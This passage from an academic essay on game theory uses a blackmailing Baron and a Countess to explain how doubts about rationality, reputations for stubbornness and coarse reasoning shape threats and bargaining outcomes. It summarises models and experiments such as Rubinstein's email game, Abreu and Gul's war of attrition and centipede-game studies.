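If Row's computer sent no messages, the game is bad and Row plays safe. If Column's computer sent none, Column thinks there is a 10/11 chance that the game is bad and a 1/11 chance that it is good but Row's first message got lost. Even if Row were sure to be bold in a good game, being bold would give Column −19/11 on average, so Column plays safe too. If Row's computer sent exactly one message, Row knows that the game is good, but there is a 10/19 chance that the message never arrived, in which case Column plays safe. Being bold would give Row −11/19 on average at best,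 so Row also plays safe.

The same argument works for two messages, three messages and so on. Rubinstein proved that if the players have common certainty of rationality, they play safe however many messages get through. If it were common knowledge that the game is good, they could both be bold and get 1 each. After twenty messages they know that the game is good, know that they know it, and so on for many levels, but according to the theory it is still irrational to be bold. Rubinstein found this counterintuitive, and in experiments with similar games, people are often bold after only a few messages.

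Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) showed in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that this sensitivity is very general. An action is rationalizable if a rational player could choose it while certain that everyone has common certainty of rationality. A player often has several rationalizable actions, and Weinstein and Yildiz proved that a small change in the player's beliefs can make any one of them the *only* rationalizable action. "Small" means that the player's beliefs about the game, beliefs about the other player's beliefs, and so on up to any level we choose, stay nearly the same. So a prediction survives all such changes only if it holds for every rationalizable action.

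In the payoff table of the two-move game, paying is rationalizable, because a Baron who is sure that the victim will pay loses nothing by planning to reveal. This is a problem for anyone who relies on subgame perfection to dismiss the Baron's threat.

A small doubt about the payoffs can make that plan sensible even if he is free to reconsider. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the secret is already out. In that case revealing it would do neither of them any harm, and the Baron would slightly enjoy it. The Countess knows whether the secret is out, but he doesn't. She certainly refuses if it is out. If he expects her to pay when it isn't, he will conclude from a refusal that the secret is out, and he will reveal. A Countess whose secret is still safe foresees this and pays. Both are rational, and this is common knowledge. (There is also an equilibrium in which she always refuses and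 he stays silent. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem concerns further changes in beliefs that would leave only one outcome.)

Others have questioned how much their theorem should worry us. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that it relaxes essentially all common knowledge assumptions about payoffs, which is needlessly demanding in many settings. My example of the leaked secret, for instance, would not arise if nobody could doubt that the scandal would ruin the Baron. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, argue that several outcomes can remain possible once players allow for a little naivety in each other's reasoning. Dekel and Gul point out that how much the theorem matters also depends on what counts as "almost" common certainty, since different definitions favour different solution concepts.

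Lederman draws another conclusion from the electronic mail game. It seems reasonable to be bold after several messages, so he argues that we should reject one of the assumptions that rule this out, and he focuses on common belief in rationality. Suppose a rational Column, whose computer has sent one message, thinks there is a 60% chance that Row is irrational and will be bold too early. Being bold is worth 7/19 to this Column, so it is the rational choice. A rational Row who thinks Column may reason like this can be bold after two messages, and so on. For any finite number of levels, we can build a case in which the players believe in each other's rationality up to that level and are still bold.

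Lederman thinks common knowledge of rationality is a technical assumption that makes models easier to solve, and that people can be perfectly rational without it. He allows that a different common knowledge assumption could be the one that fails, but the experiments fit models in which people reason only a few steps ahead. If he is right, backward induction does little to protect a long row of targets. The lack of common belief in rationality helps both players in the electronic mail game, but in blackmail it helps the Baron at his targets' expense.

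### Choosing the doubt

Kreps and Wilson raised a serious objection to their own approach, suspecting that a theorist could get "whatever one wishes" out of a long game by choosing the right small uncertainty. Weinstein and Yildiz later proved something close to this for endlessly repeated games in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*. They showed that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could guarantee alone, some small change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones.

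In the blackmail case, if the targets suspect that the Baron may be a man who always reveals the secret unless he gets 10, he can get almost 10 from each of them by imitating such a man. If they suspect that he may insist on 50, he can get almost 50 the same way. The model explains why a threat works, but the amount he can get depends on which stubborn man we assume the targets have in mind.

Not every doubt helps the Baron, however. If the targets gave a small probability to a Baron who reveals the secrets of everyone who *pays*, the rational Baron would gain nothing by imitating that type. Fudenberg and Levine's result implies that a patient Baron can secure nearly the full benefit if the targets give some probability to the type he would most like to imitate, whatever other types they consider possible. This limits how much a theorist can change the outcome by choosing which other types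 to include.

Milgrom and Roberts suggested choosing only types whose presence leads to behaviour consistent with their existence. But an effective reputation leaves little evidence of whether such types exist. They cited early twentieth-century government studies that found shipping companies using "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter later rivals. Kreps and Wilson thought that game theory could not help in choosing the initial doubt, so the choice has to rest on evidence about what targets believe.

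## How does possible stubbornness decide who gets what in bargaining?

In the last section's models, a patient Baron could get almost any sum that his targets thought he might insist on, because only he could gain by seeming stubborn. When two people bargain at length, both can pretend to be stubborn, and each has to decide how long to keep pretending when the other may really be stubborn.

Suppose a collector offers the Baron and the Countess 100 for their love letters, with the names cut out. Each has half of the letters and the collector wants all of them, so they get nothing until they agree how to divide the money. Either can threaten to hold out for a bigger share. This threat too is costly to carry out, because the money is worth less to both of them the longer they wait.

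### Bargaining without doubt

Rubinstein published the standard model of such bargaining in 1982. One person proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they wait a fixed time and swap roles, and they can repeat this forever. Suppose each wait lasts a week and makes any sum worth 10% less to both.

*Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) shows that any division of the money can be a Nash equilibrium of this game. Suppose the Baron always demands 80 and refuses anything less, while the Countess always offers him 80 and refuses to take less than 20. Neither gains by switching alone, but the Baron's threat to refuse less than 80 is empty. If he expects 80 next week, which is worth 72 to him today, he should accept an offer of 75 today, even though he plans to refuse it.

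Subgame perfection removes these threats and leaves only one division. Let *M* be the largest share of the money that a proposer can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium and *m* the smallest. Let δ be today's value of receiving 1 next week, which is 0.9 here. Anyone who refuses an offer becomes the proposer a week later, so a responder accepts anything above δ*M* and rejects anything below δ*m*. Therefore

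*m* ≥ 1 − δ*M* and *M* ≤ 1 − δ*m*

Substituting each inequality into the other gives *m* ≥ 1/(1 + δ) and *M* ≤ 1/(1 + δ), so both equal 1/(1 + δ). The proposer asks for 52.6 and the other accepts 47.4 at once, because 52.6 next week is worth 47.4 today. More generally, a proposer with discount factor δ₁ gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), so more patient bargainers get more. If a week's delay reduced the value of the Countess's share by 20% instead of 10%, a Baron who proposed first would get 71. If the waits are very short, two equally patient people get about 50 each.

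The Baron and the Countess can also reach this division by reasoning about each other's reasoning. Nobody can get more than 100 next week, so a rational responder accepts anything above 90 today, and a proposer who knows this gets at least 10. A responder who knows that a proposer gets at least 10 will never take less than 9, so a proposer gets at most 91. The next step raises the proposer's minimum to 18.1, the one after lowers the maximum to 83.7, and so on. Each step shrinks the range by a tenth and requires one more level of knowledge about the other player's rationality. Narrowing the range to 52.6 takes infinitely many levels, and this knowledge has to hold after every surprising offer, as in Aumann's theorem.

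A threat to walk away is empty here too, unless the person making it has a better alternative. Suppose another buyer would pay the Baron 30 for his half of the letters. The Countess can ignore his threat to sell elsewhere, because he can expect at least 47 from her. If the other buyer would pay 60, she has to match that but need not offer much more. Economists call this the outside option principle. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2026) shows that it can fail when the alternative is a negotiation with somebody else.

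The argument also requires exactly two bargainers. Ray describes equilibria among three or more patient people that support many different divisions. The group makes refusals credible by giving the whole sum to anyone who rejects a forbidden proposal.

### The war of attrition

In a 1991 textbook, Roger Myerson analyzed bargaining with a small chance that one of the bargainers always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. If both are patient, the possibly stubborn one gets nearly all of that share, even if delay hurts him more than his opponent. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) extended this to the case where either side may be stubborn.

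Suppose the Baron and the Countess each demand 60. There is a 10% chance that he is stubborn and a 1% chance that she is. Offers come very quickly, and money loses 1% of its value each week for both of them.

A rational bargainer who lowers their demand to, say, 55 proves that they aren't stubborn, while the other still might be. By Myerson's result, the one who compromised then has to accept the other's demand almost at once. So each of them only has to decide when to give in and take 40. Abreu and Gul proved that this is true however the two take turns, as long as both can make offers frequently. Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition.

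A rational Baron will wait only if the Countess may soon give in. Waiting a week costs him 1% of the 40 that he could take now, or 0.4. If she gives in, he gets 60 instead of 40, a gain of 20. He is therefore indifferent when the chance that she gives in during the week is 0.4/20, or 2%. She makes the same calculation about him. If the Baron demands a share *b* and the Countess a share *c*, and their discount rates are *r*_B and *r*_C, the rates at which they give in are:

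λ_C = *r*_B(1 − *c*) / (*b* + *c* − 1)

λ_B = *r*_C(1 − *b*) / (*b* + *c* − 1)

Stubborn people never give in, so each side's reputation for stubbornness grows by 2% each week they hold out. The Baron's would rise from 10% to certainty in 115 weeks, while hers would take 230 because it starts at 1%.

But in equilibrium, each side must become certain that the other is stubborn at the same moment. Suppose the Countess became certain about the Baron first. If she were rational, she would then give in immediately. A rational Baron would foresee this and stop giving in shortly beforehand. But the Countess is willing to wait only if he keeps giving in at 2% a week, so this can't be an equilibrium.

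The Countess therefore needs a head start, and she can get one only by giving in at the very beginning with some probability. If she does so 90% of the time, the remaining 10% includes the 1% in which she is stubborn. A Countess who is still holding out after the first moment is then stubborn with probability 1/10, the same as the Baron. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, give the general formula. If *z*_B and *z*_C are the starting probabilities and the Countess is the weaker side, she gives in at once with probability

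1 − *z*_C · *z*_B^(−λ_C/λ_B)

which is 1 − 0.01/0.1 here. The Baron never gives in at the first moment. If both might do so, each would gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other did.

A rational Baron gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40, or 58, on average, and a rational Countess gets 40. If the Countess doesn't give in at the start, one of them has an even chance of giving in within about 17 weeks. In one case in a thousand, both are stubborn and they never sell the letters. The Baron's threat to hold out for ever is a bluff nine times in ten, but the Countess usually gives in to it at once.

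### The advantage of asking for less

A greedier Baron would do worse. If he demands 80, the Countess gets only 20 by giving in, so she loses little by waiting, and he can keep her waiting by conceding at a slow rate. His reputation for stubbornness therefore grows slowly. She can then match his strength by demanding 60, even though she is ten times less likely to be stubborn. If she demands 50, the Baron is the weaker side and gives in at once 37% of the time.

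When both sides are very unlikely to be stubborn, the size of their demands matters more than which of them is likelier to be stubborn. Suppose the Baron demands 60 and has a one in a million chance of being stubborn, while the Countess demands 50 and has a one in ten million chance. Because she demands less, her reputation for stubbornness grows 25% faster than his, and both start low enough that hers has time to overtake his. He therefore gives in at once 60% of the time. If both chances were a hundred trillion times smaller, he would do so 99.9% of the time.

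Rational bargainers who can choose which stubborn type to imitate therefore pick a moderate one. Abreu and Gul show that as the two sides' chances of being stubborn shrink towards zero at the same rate, each side can secure about the share it would get in Rubinstein's model with frequent offers, provided that the possible stubborn types include one who demands about that much. For equally patient people, that share is 50. So a tiny doubt about both sides' rationality hardly changes the division, even though a tiny doubt about the chain store's rationality let it keep out nearly all its rivals.

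Abreu and David Pearce later modeled bargainers who can hurt each other while they negotiate. As stubbornness becomes very unlikely, the outcome approaches the one in Nash's threat model. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that this result requires stubborn people to announce truthfully how they will behave. If someone who claims to be permanently stubborn is more likely to tire eventually, the other side has a reason to wait.

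### Which kind of stubbornness?

In Abreu and Gul's model, stubborn people can't choose what to demand. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2022) lets them choose their opening demand, but they can't retreat from it afterwards. With this small change the prediction no longer holds, because almost any payoff, and a delay of any length, can occur in equilibrium, even when stubbornness is very unlikely.

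The reason is that the Baron's reputation for stubbornness can now depend on how much he demands. If the Countess takes a demand of 70 as a sign of stubbornness and a demand of 50 as a sign of weakness, a rational Baron may do better to ask for 70. If she interpreted the demands differently, a different demand would be attractive. Sanktjohanser thinks this model suits political leaders who know privately whether their voters would punish them for backing down. Abreu and Gul's model may suit an employee whose manager has sent her to deliver a demand and given her no power to negotiate.

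Stubborn people don't have to be irrational, either. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Deepal Basak in which some bargainers would rather have no deal than a share below a private minimum. Those with a low minimum imitate those with a high one, and the result is the same war of attrition. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2024) returns to Schelling's idea that bargainers can commit themselves because they lose something by backing down. How far they can commit depends on what they have demanded.

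Stubbornness also stops being an advantage if the other side has a good enough alternative. Suppose the Baron and the Countess could each sell their own half of the letters for 45, which is less than the 50 they expect from a normal agreement but more than the 40 they would get by giving in. Either of them would leave once convinced that the other was stubborn, so pretending to be stubborn would only drive a rational opponent away. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that in such cases the bargainers settle immediately, on the terms they would have reached if stubbornness were impossible. The outside offer of 45 matters here only because stubbornness is possible, and it would make no difference in Rubinstein's model.

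This result depends on the stubborn demands being so high that the other bargainer does better by leaving than by giving in. If the Baron demanded 52 instead, the Countess could get 48 by giving in, and she would no longer prefer to leave.

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2014) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Some subjects did not know whether they faced another person or a computer that would never change its demand. They made the computer's demand more often than subjects who knew they were facing people, which suggests they understood the benefit of seeming stubborn. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. In a later experiment that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, outside options made people imitate the computer less but did not reduce waste, because subjects walked away too often.

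### What the Baron can secure with less knowledge

In Abreu and Gul's model, stubborn people know that they are stubborn before they make a demand. In Kambe's 1999 model, both bargainers are rational when they choose their demands, but each may then become bound to their own. For example, a company might forbid its manager to compromise after a poor fundraising round. A demand in this model reveals nothing about who will be bound, because nobody knows that yet.

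Each side asks for as much as it can without losing the race that would follow. If the Baron has a 10% chance of becoming bound and the Countess a 1% chance, they immediately agree on 67 for him and 33 for her. He gets about twice as much because the logarithm of 0.01 is twice that of 0.1.

Both models assume that the probabilities of commitment are common knowledge and that each side's strategy is a best reply to what the other really does. Wolitzky (2011), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, drops the second assumption and weakens the first. Suppose the Baron announces a whole path of demands, which may change over time. He knows only that the Countess is rational and that she gives at least some probability ε to his being bound to the path. He has no idea what she thinks he will do if he isn't bound. The largest share he can guarantee himself is

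1 / (1 − ln ε)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Probability that he is bound | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 7% |

To secure this share, he demands it at first and then raises his demand just fast enough to make up for the delay. With a 1-in-10 chance and money losing 1% of its value a week, he would start at 30, ask for 50 after about 50 weeks, and demand everything after 119 weeks. If the Countess accepts at any point before then, the deal is worth 30 to him in today's money.

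The formula comes from finding the belief that would make the Countess hold out longest. She would have to expect a Baron who isn't bound to suddenly give her everything, at a rate just high enough to make waiting worthwhile. She would accept now if she expected a lower rate, while a higher one would make her conclude sooner that he was bound if he held firm.

Let *u* be his opening share and *r* the discount rate, so that he demands *u*e^(*rt*) at time *t*. While she waits, she loses *r* times the share she could have now, plus the rate at which his demand rises, which add up to *r*. If he gives in, she gains the share he was demanding. To keep her waiting, he must therefore give in at rate *r*/(*u*e^(*rt*)).

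If he never gives in, she becomes certain that he is bound at the time *T* when these rates have added up to −ln ε:

(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *u* = −ln ε

She then accepts, provided he isn't yet demanding everything. That means *u*e^(*rT*) must be below 1, or e^(−*rT*) above *u*. By the equation, e^(−*rT*) is 1 + *u* ln ε, so this holds whenever *u* is below 1/(1 − ln ε).

If the Baron has to name one figure and stick to it, his best demand with a 1-in-10 chance of commitment is about 25, and delay may reduce its value to 12. When commitment is very unlikely, a rising demand guarantees about 2.7 times as much as a fixed one.

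He may get far more than the guarantee. Wolitzky shows that he can know the Countess is rational and still expect any share from the guaranteed one up to almost the whole. The guarantee stays the same even if he also knows that she knows that he is rational unless bound, and so on, because the belief that makes her hold out longest is still reasonable for her to have.

### Delay without stubbornness

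Stubbornness is a poor explanation for delay between people who know each other well. In a supplement to *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, the economist Amanda Friedenberg points out that a union that has seen a firm make a concession knows the firm could compromise then. The union can suspect that the firm is unable to compromise now only if it thinks the firm has changed, perhaps because a new negotiator has different incentives.

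Friedenberg's *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* (2019) shows that agreement can be delayed even if nobody is stubborn and nobody is uncertain about the payoffs. The bargainers are rational and have common strong belief in rationality, the condition under which the Countess took the Baron's letter for a bluff. They also know how the talks will go if nobody does anything unexpected, and are uncertain only about what would happen after an unexpected move.

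Suppose the Baron and the Countess both expect to split the money equally next week, when it will be worth 10% less, so that each share is worth 45 today. If the Baron offered her 50 now and she accepted, both would be better off. But he fears that she would take the early offer as a sign that she could get 70 next week, which is worth 63 today. She would then refuse 50, and any offer she would accept would leave him with less than 37, so he waits.

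Friedenberg calls this second-order optimism. In a simpler kind of delay, two people go to court because each expects the judge to award them most of the money. Here the Countess isn't optimistic, but the Baron believes a good offer would make her so. He never makes one, so he never finds out whether he is right. W. P. Carey magazine's *Why negotiations fail* (2014) reports that a mediator may help parties overcome this fear.

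The beliefs that the model allows affect how easily such delay can occur. Suppose there are only three rounds and the Baron proposes in the first and last. By backward induction, he asks for 91 at once and the Countess accepts. Friedenberg proves that in a three-round game this is the only possible result if the model contains enough beliefs. So if the Baron and the Countess delay in such a game, it is partly because they have ruled out some ways the other might think.

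Bargainers may also disagree about how likely the other is to be stubborn. Zhao's (2021) master's thesis, *Bargaining with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, adds to Abreu and Gul's model a private, imperfect signal that each side receives about the other. A bargainer whose signal suggests a stubborn opponent gives in early, while one with a more favorable signal waits until every rational opponent who received bad news would have given in. Extra information can therefore shorten or lengthen a dispute. Bargainers who expect an accurate signal also tend to open with higher demands, and some delay remains even when stubbornness is extremely unlikely.

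### How much the parties have to know

The models can be compared using the same two people, with a 10% chance that the Baron is stubborn or bound and a 1% chance that the Countess is:

| Model | What the two have to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein | Payoffs and rationality are common knowledge, whatever happens | 50 each at once (no stubbornness) |
| Abreu and Gul | The chances of stubbornness are common knowledge, and each correctly predicts the other's strategy | 58 for him and 40 for her if both demand 60, with some delay |
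| Kambe | The same, but nobody knows who will be bound when they choose their demands | 67 for him and 33 for her at once |
| Wolitzky | Each is rational, and knows that the other is rational unless bound and thinks commitment at least this likely | At least 30 for him and 16 for her |
| Friedenberg | Payoffs are common knowledge, with common strong belief in rationality | Delay is possible (no stubbornness) |

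Even when each side knows only that the other is rational unless bound, the Baron still gains from the chance that he is bound. His gain shrinks slowly as that chance falls. Reducing it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 would lower his guarantee from 30 to about 10. A bargainer who is far more patient than the other can still secure nearly everything, as in the earlier models of reputation.

Immediate agreement requires stronger assumptions. Rubinstein's bargainers need knowledge that they would keep after any surprise, and without it even sophisticated people may wait. The exact division depends just as much on the assumptions. In Abreu and Gul's race, the Countess usually gives in because she is ten times less likely to be stubborn, but in Wolitzky's model, her 1% chance of being bound reduces the Baron's guarantee by only 1%. Their two guarantees add up to 46, and knowing that the other is rational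 doesn't determine who gets the remaining 54, or whether they lose it by waiting.

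## Under what conditions can beliefs about rationality be manipulated?

So far, threateners have mostly profited from doubts their targets already had about their rationality. A Baron whose targets are too sure he is rational would like to create such a doubt or enlarge a small one. His chances depend largely on whether the target understands what he is trying to do.

### The limit on persuasion

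A person who updates her beliefs correctly can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. If the Countess is sure that tomorrow's post will leave her more afraid of the Baron, she should already be more afraid today. Her present estimate equals the average of the estimates she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A threat can therefore raise her estimate only if the absence of a threat would lower it.

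Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the Baron is a commitment type, who always threatens and always reveals if she refuses. Otherwise he is ordinary and would stay silent if she refused. If an ordinary Baron loses nothing by threatening, he always threatens too. A threat then leaves her estimate at 5%, as would a display of rage that lost him nothing, and she refuses.

Now suppose that making a threat costs 1. Ordinary Barons can't all threaten, because she would still refuse and each of them would lose 1. They can't all hold back either. Only commitment types would then threaten, so she would pay, and an ordinary Baron could gain 9 by joining in. In equilibrium he randomises. If he threatens with probability *x*, her estimate after a threat is

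0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*x*)

This equals 10%, her critical probability, when *x* is 9/19. She is then indifferent between paying and refusing, so she can randomise too. She pays one time in ten, so an ordinary Baron who threatens her gets 9 with probability 1/10 and −1 with probability 9/10. That averages 0, the same as he gets by not threatening.

Out of 1,000 Barons, 50 are commitment types and 450 of the other 950 imitate them. The Countess therefore receives a threat half the time. A threat raises her estimate of the probability that the Baron is a commitment type from 5% to 10%, and the absence of a threat lowers it to 0, so her average estimate is still 5%. No strategy could raise a careful Countess's estimate to 10% more than half the time, because her average estimate would then exceed 5%. If the Baron is ordinary, her estimate falls on average to about 4.7%.

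The ordinary Baron also makes no profit. A more expensive threat is more persuasive, but the expense cancels his gain. If the threat cost him 3, for example, she would pay three times in ten. To profit from a single careful target, he needs her belief to start at 10% or above, in which case every Baron threatens and she always pays. The Countess loses 5 on average whether threats are free or cost 1. When they are free, she refuses everyone and 5% of Barons ruin her. When they cost 1, half of the Barons threaten, and she loses 10 on average per threat whether she pays or refuses.

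### What the Baron needs

A display of irrationality can work only if the target already thinks that some irrational types are possible. If the Countess assigned irrationality a probability of exactly 0, no letter could raise it. Governments seem to have such doubts about each other. The New York Times reported that in late 2005 the American general John Abizaid worried that Iran's new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, seemed unbalanced or even crazy.

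Imitation also has to cost the Baron less than he could gain from it. If a threat cost more than 10, no ordinary Baron would make one, and she could safely treat any threat as genuine. She also has to be likely enough to notice the display. Suppose the Baron spends 1 on a public rage that has an 8% chance of reaching her. Even if she were certain to pay him 10 on hearing of it, he would receive only 0.8 on average, which is less than he spent, so he would not do it.

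Finally, she can be manipulated only if she does not already discount the evidence she sees. In equilibrium she knows how often ordinary Barons imitate dangerous ones, and she corrects for it. But suppose Barons lose nothing by making threats and every ordinary Baron makes one, while she thinks only 20% of them do. She then infers from a threat that the Baron has a 21% chance of being dangerous, when the true figure is 5%, and she pays every time. The limit on persuasion no longer protects her, because it applies only to people who know how the evidence arises.

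### Reasoning in coarse categories

A target could keep making such a mistake even if everything she knew about threateners was true. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing actions to induce mistaken inferences and exploit them. The people in their model know how others behave on average but not how that behaviour varies with the situation. In the published version, *A Theory of Deception*, this coarse knowledge must be correct, and people adopt the simplest theory that fits it.

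An example with invented numbers applies this idea to the Baron. Ordinary Barons always carry out small threats, which do them almost no harm, and never carry out ruinous ones. Small threats make up 5% of the threats that targets refuse, so ordinary Barons carry out 5% of refused threats overall. The Countess knows this average but doesn't know that it depends on the size of the threats. She also knows that 5% of Barons are commitment types who carry out every threat.

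When a Baron she knows nothing about makes a ruinous threat, she puts the chance that he will carry it out at 9.75%, and refuses. This is the 5% chance that he is a commitment type, plus the 95% × 5% chance that he is an ordinary Baron who carries it out anyway. A cunning Baron therefore starts with a smaller threat, to tell her friends that she cheats at cards. She refuses, and he tells them. A commitment type was certain to do this, while an ordinary Baron had only a 5% chance of doing it, so she raises her odds that he is a commitment type from 5:95 to 5:4.75, or 51%. When he then threatens to reveal the affair, she puts the chance that he will do it at about 54%, and pays.

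A Countess who knew the whole pattern would have learned nothing from the gossip about cards, since both kinds of Baron carry out small threats. The coarse Countess's belief moves from 5% to 51% every time, and correct updating would never produce such a predictable shift. She attributes to the Baron's character something that any Baron would have done in that situation. Psychologists call this tendency the fundamental attribution error, and Ettinger and Jehiel present their model as a formal version of it.

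*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021) tested a related tactic in the laboratory. Senders, some benevolent and some malevolent, made a series of statements to receivers, and one "key period" counted for more than the others. About 25% of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied, which earned them more than the other strategies observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no special caution when the key period came. Standard theory did not predict these results, but they fit a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely. The experiment concerned lies rather than threats, but the malevolent senders built up credibility in the same way as the Baron did with his gossip.

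In a complex environment, people may not learn the finer pattern from experience. Jehiel (2026) argues in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that they form expectations about too many situations to gather enough evidence on each, so they rely on summary statistics. This seems especially likely for blackmail, where most targets have little experience and earlier victims have good reasons to keep quiet.

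### Emotions as guarantees

A person may actually have a dangerous temper rather than pretend to have one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in a 1987 essay that emotions can guarantee threats and promises that self-interest alone would not make credible. A man who is furious after a refusal may want revenge more than he fears ruin, and so carry out his threat even though no contract binds him to it. Robert Frank developed a similar argument in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* and stressed that feelings have outward signs, such as blushing, that are hard to fake.

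The argument depends on the outward signs. Suppose some Barons are vengeful, and measure payoffs in money and reputation, excluding the pleasure of revenge. If the Countess can recognise the vengeful Barons, she pays them and refuses the calm ones, so vengeful Barons get 10 and calm ones get 0. If she can't tell them apart and fewer than 10% are vengeful, she refuses everyone, and the vengeful Barons ruin themselves and get −100. If she can't tell them apart and more than 10% are vengeful, she pays everyone, so a calm Baron also gets 10, without the risk of ruining himself if someone refuses.

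She must also recognise a vengeful Baron very reliably. If she refuses every vengeful Baron she fails to recognise, he takes the same gamble as a Baron who binds himself to his threat, and he gains only if she recognises him more than about 91% of the time.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proves a general result for a model in which people act on their preferences but evolution favours whoever does best in material terms. If nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, so an unusual temper can't support any outcome that ordinary self-interest couldn't. If everyone can observe them, a stable outcome has to be efficient, so vengefulness would not last if vengeful people kept clashing with proud people and ruining both sides.

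(The outcome in which the Countess pays is a Nash equilibrium, although it rests on an empty threat, so the theorem does not exclude it when tempers are hidden. But calm Barons would collect the same 10 as vengeful ones.)

The results mostly change little when observation is almost perfect or almost absent. But Dekel and colleagues found that even a tiny chance of observing preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if preferences were hidden. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that this depends on how informative the observation is. A rare but unmistakable sign of someone's temper can have this effect, while a vague one cannot, however often people see it. For a wider class of games, *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) found that players nearly always benefit from some distortion of their real interests,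 because of how opponents respond to it.

### Anger and caution in the laboratory

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze tested something close to an angry threat in 1982, with 42 economics students in Cologne. In their ultimatum game, one student proposed how to divide a sum of up to 10 marks, and the other could accept or refuse. A refusal left both with nothing. By backward induction, the second student should accept any positive amount, so the first should offer almost nothing. The proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered half. When the students played again a week later, the average offer was still 32%. Later experiments confirmed that people often reject profitable offers they consider unfair.

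Anger of this kind also protects calm people. If an offer of 4 marks out of 10 is sure to be accepted, an offer of 1 is better for the proposer only if the chance of refusal is below one in three. When enough people are known to refuse insulting offers, a proposer who can't tell who they are has to treat everyone well. Fear of refusal only partly explains generous offers, though. When Robert Forsythe and colleagues took away the second person's power to refuse in a 1994 study, offers fell, but many people still gave something.

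Gintis (2005) argues that such results count against the idea that rational people care only about themselves, not against the rational actor model itself. A responder who refuses 1 mark may prefer punishing greed to having the money. But the proposer has to allow for refusals whether they come from anger or confusion.

The experiment by Beard and Beil, in which most first players took a safe sum rather than rely on a stranger's self-interest, included two versions that come close to blackmail. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment*, collected the figures. In both versions, the first player could take $9.75 or hand over the decision. The second player then chose between $10 for the first player and $5 for himself, or $3 each. The versions differed only in what the second player got if the first took the safe sum:

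| Second player's payoff if the first plays safe | First players who played safe | Second players who chose $3 each when given the choice |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 47% | 0% |
| $6 | 86% | 0% |

In the first version, handing over the decision did the second player a favour. In the second, it cost him at least $1, and he could retaliate by giving up $2 to take $7 from the first player. Taking the safe sum in the second version is like paying the Baron. Nobody made a threat, and none of the second players who got the chance retaliated, but giving second players a possible grievance was enough to make most first players take the safe sum. The samples were small, and because few first players handed over the decision in the second version, few second players had a chance to retaliate.

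Information about a partner can also change how willing people are to rely on him. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn report that in earlier work, they let second players send messages about what they would do, or let first players see the second players' past decisions. Pairs more often reached the outcome that was best for both players, although the second players' behaviour hardly changed. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from first players becoming more willing to rely on second players.

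Some people don't use beliefs about their partner at all. Hanaki and colleagues had some of their 200 subjects play against a computer and told them in bold type that it would always make the profitable choice, which removed any doubt about the other side's rationality. Such doubt affected the choices of subjects who scored well on Raven's test, a non-verbal test of reasoning, but not those of subjects with low scores. A performance designed to change a target's view of the Baron's rationality would not work on someone who never considers it.

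### When the opponent is a chess master

The most direct way to test whether beliefs about rationality matter is to change the opponent. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, did this with the Centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. In their version, the first player could stop at once, as backward induction requires, and take $4, leaving $1 for the second. If both players passed every time, the first got $256 and the second $64.

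Among 211 pairs at chess tournaments, 69% of first players stopped at the first move. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) reports that all 26 grandmasters did so, as did 76% of international masters, who hold the next highest title. Only 7.5% of students did. Palacios-Huerta and Volij then mixed the two groups in a laboratory. When students knew they were playing against chess players, games ended at the first move about ten times as often as when students played each other.

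*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) repeated the tournament experiment in Chicago and Philadelphia and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9% of 102 first players stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. The same people also played a race to 100, which tested whether they could reason backward. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57% of pairs, one player got to 10 and made no mistake from there. Of the fifteen people who played perfectly in both this race and a harder version, ten moved first in the Centipede, and none of those ten stopped at once.

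First players who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for those who stopped. One grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy, but "this man is my friend. I can trust him." Levitt and colleagues suggest that cooperation comes naturally to tournament players, who sometimes agree on draws or share prize money.

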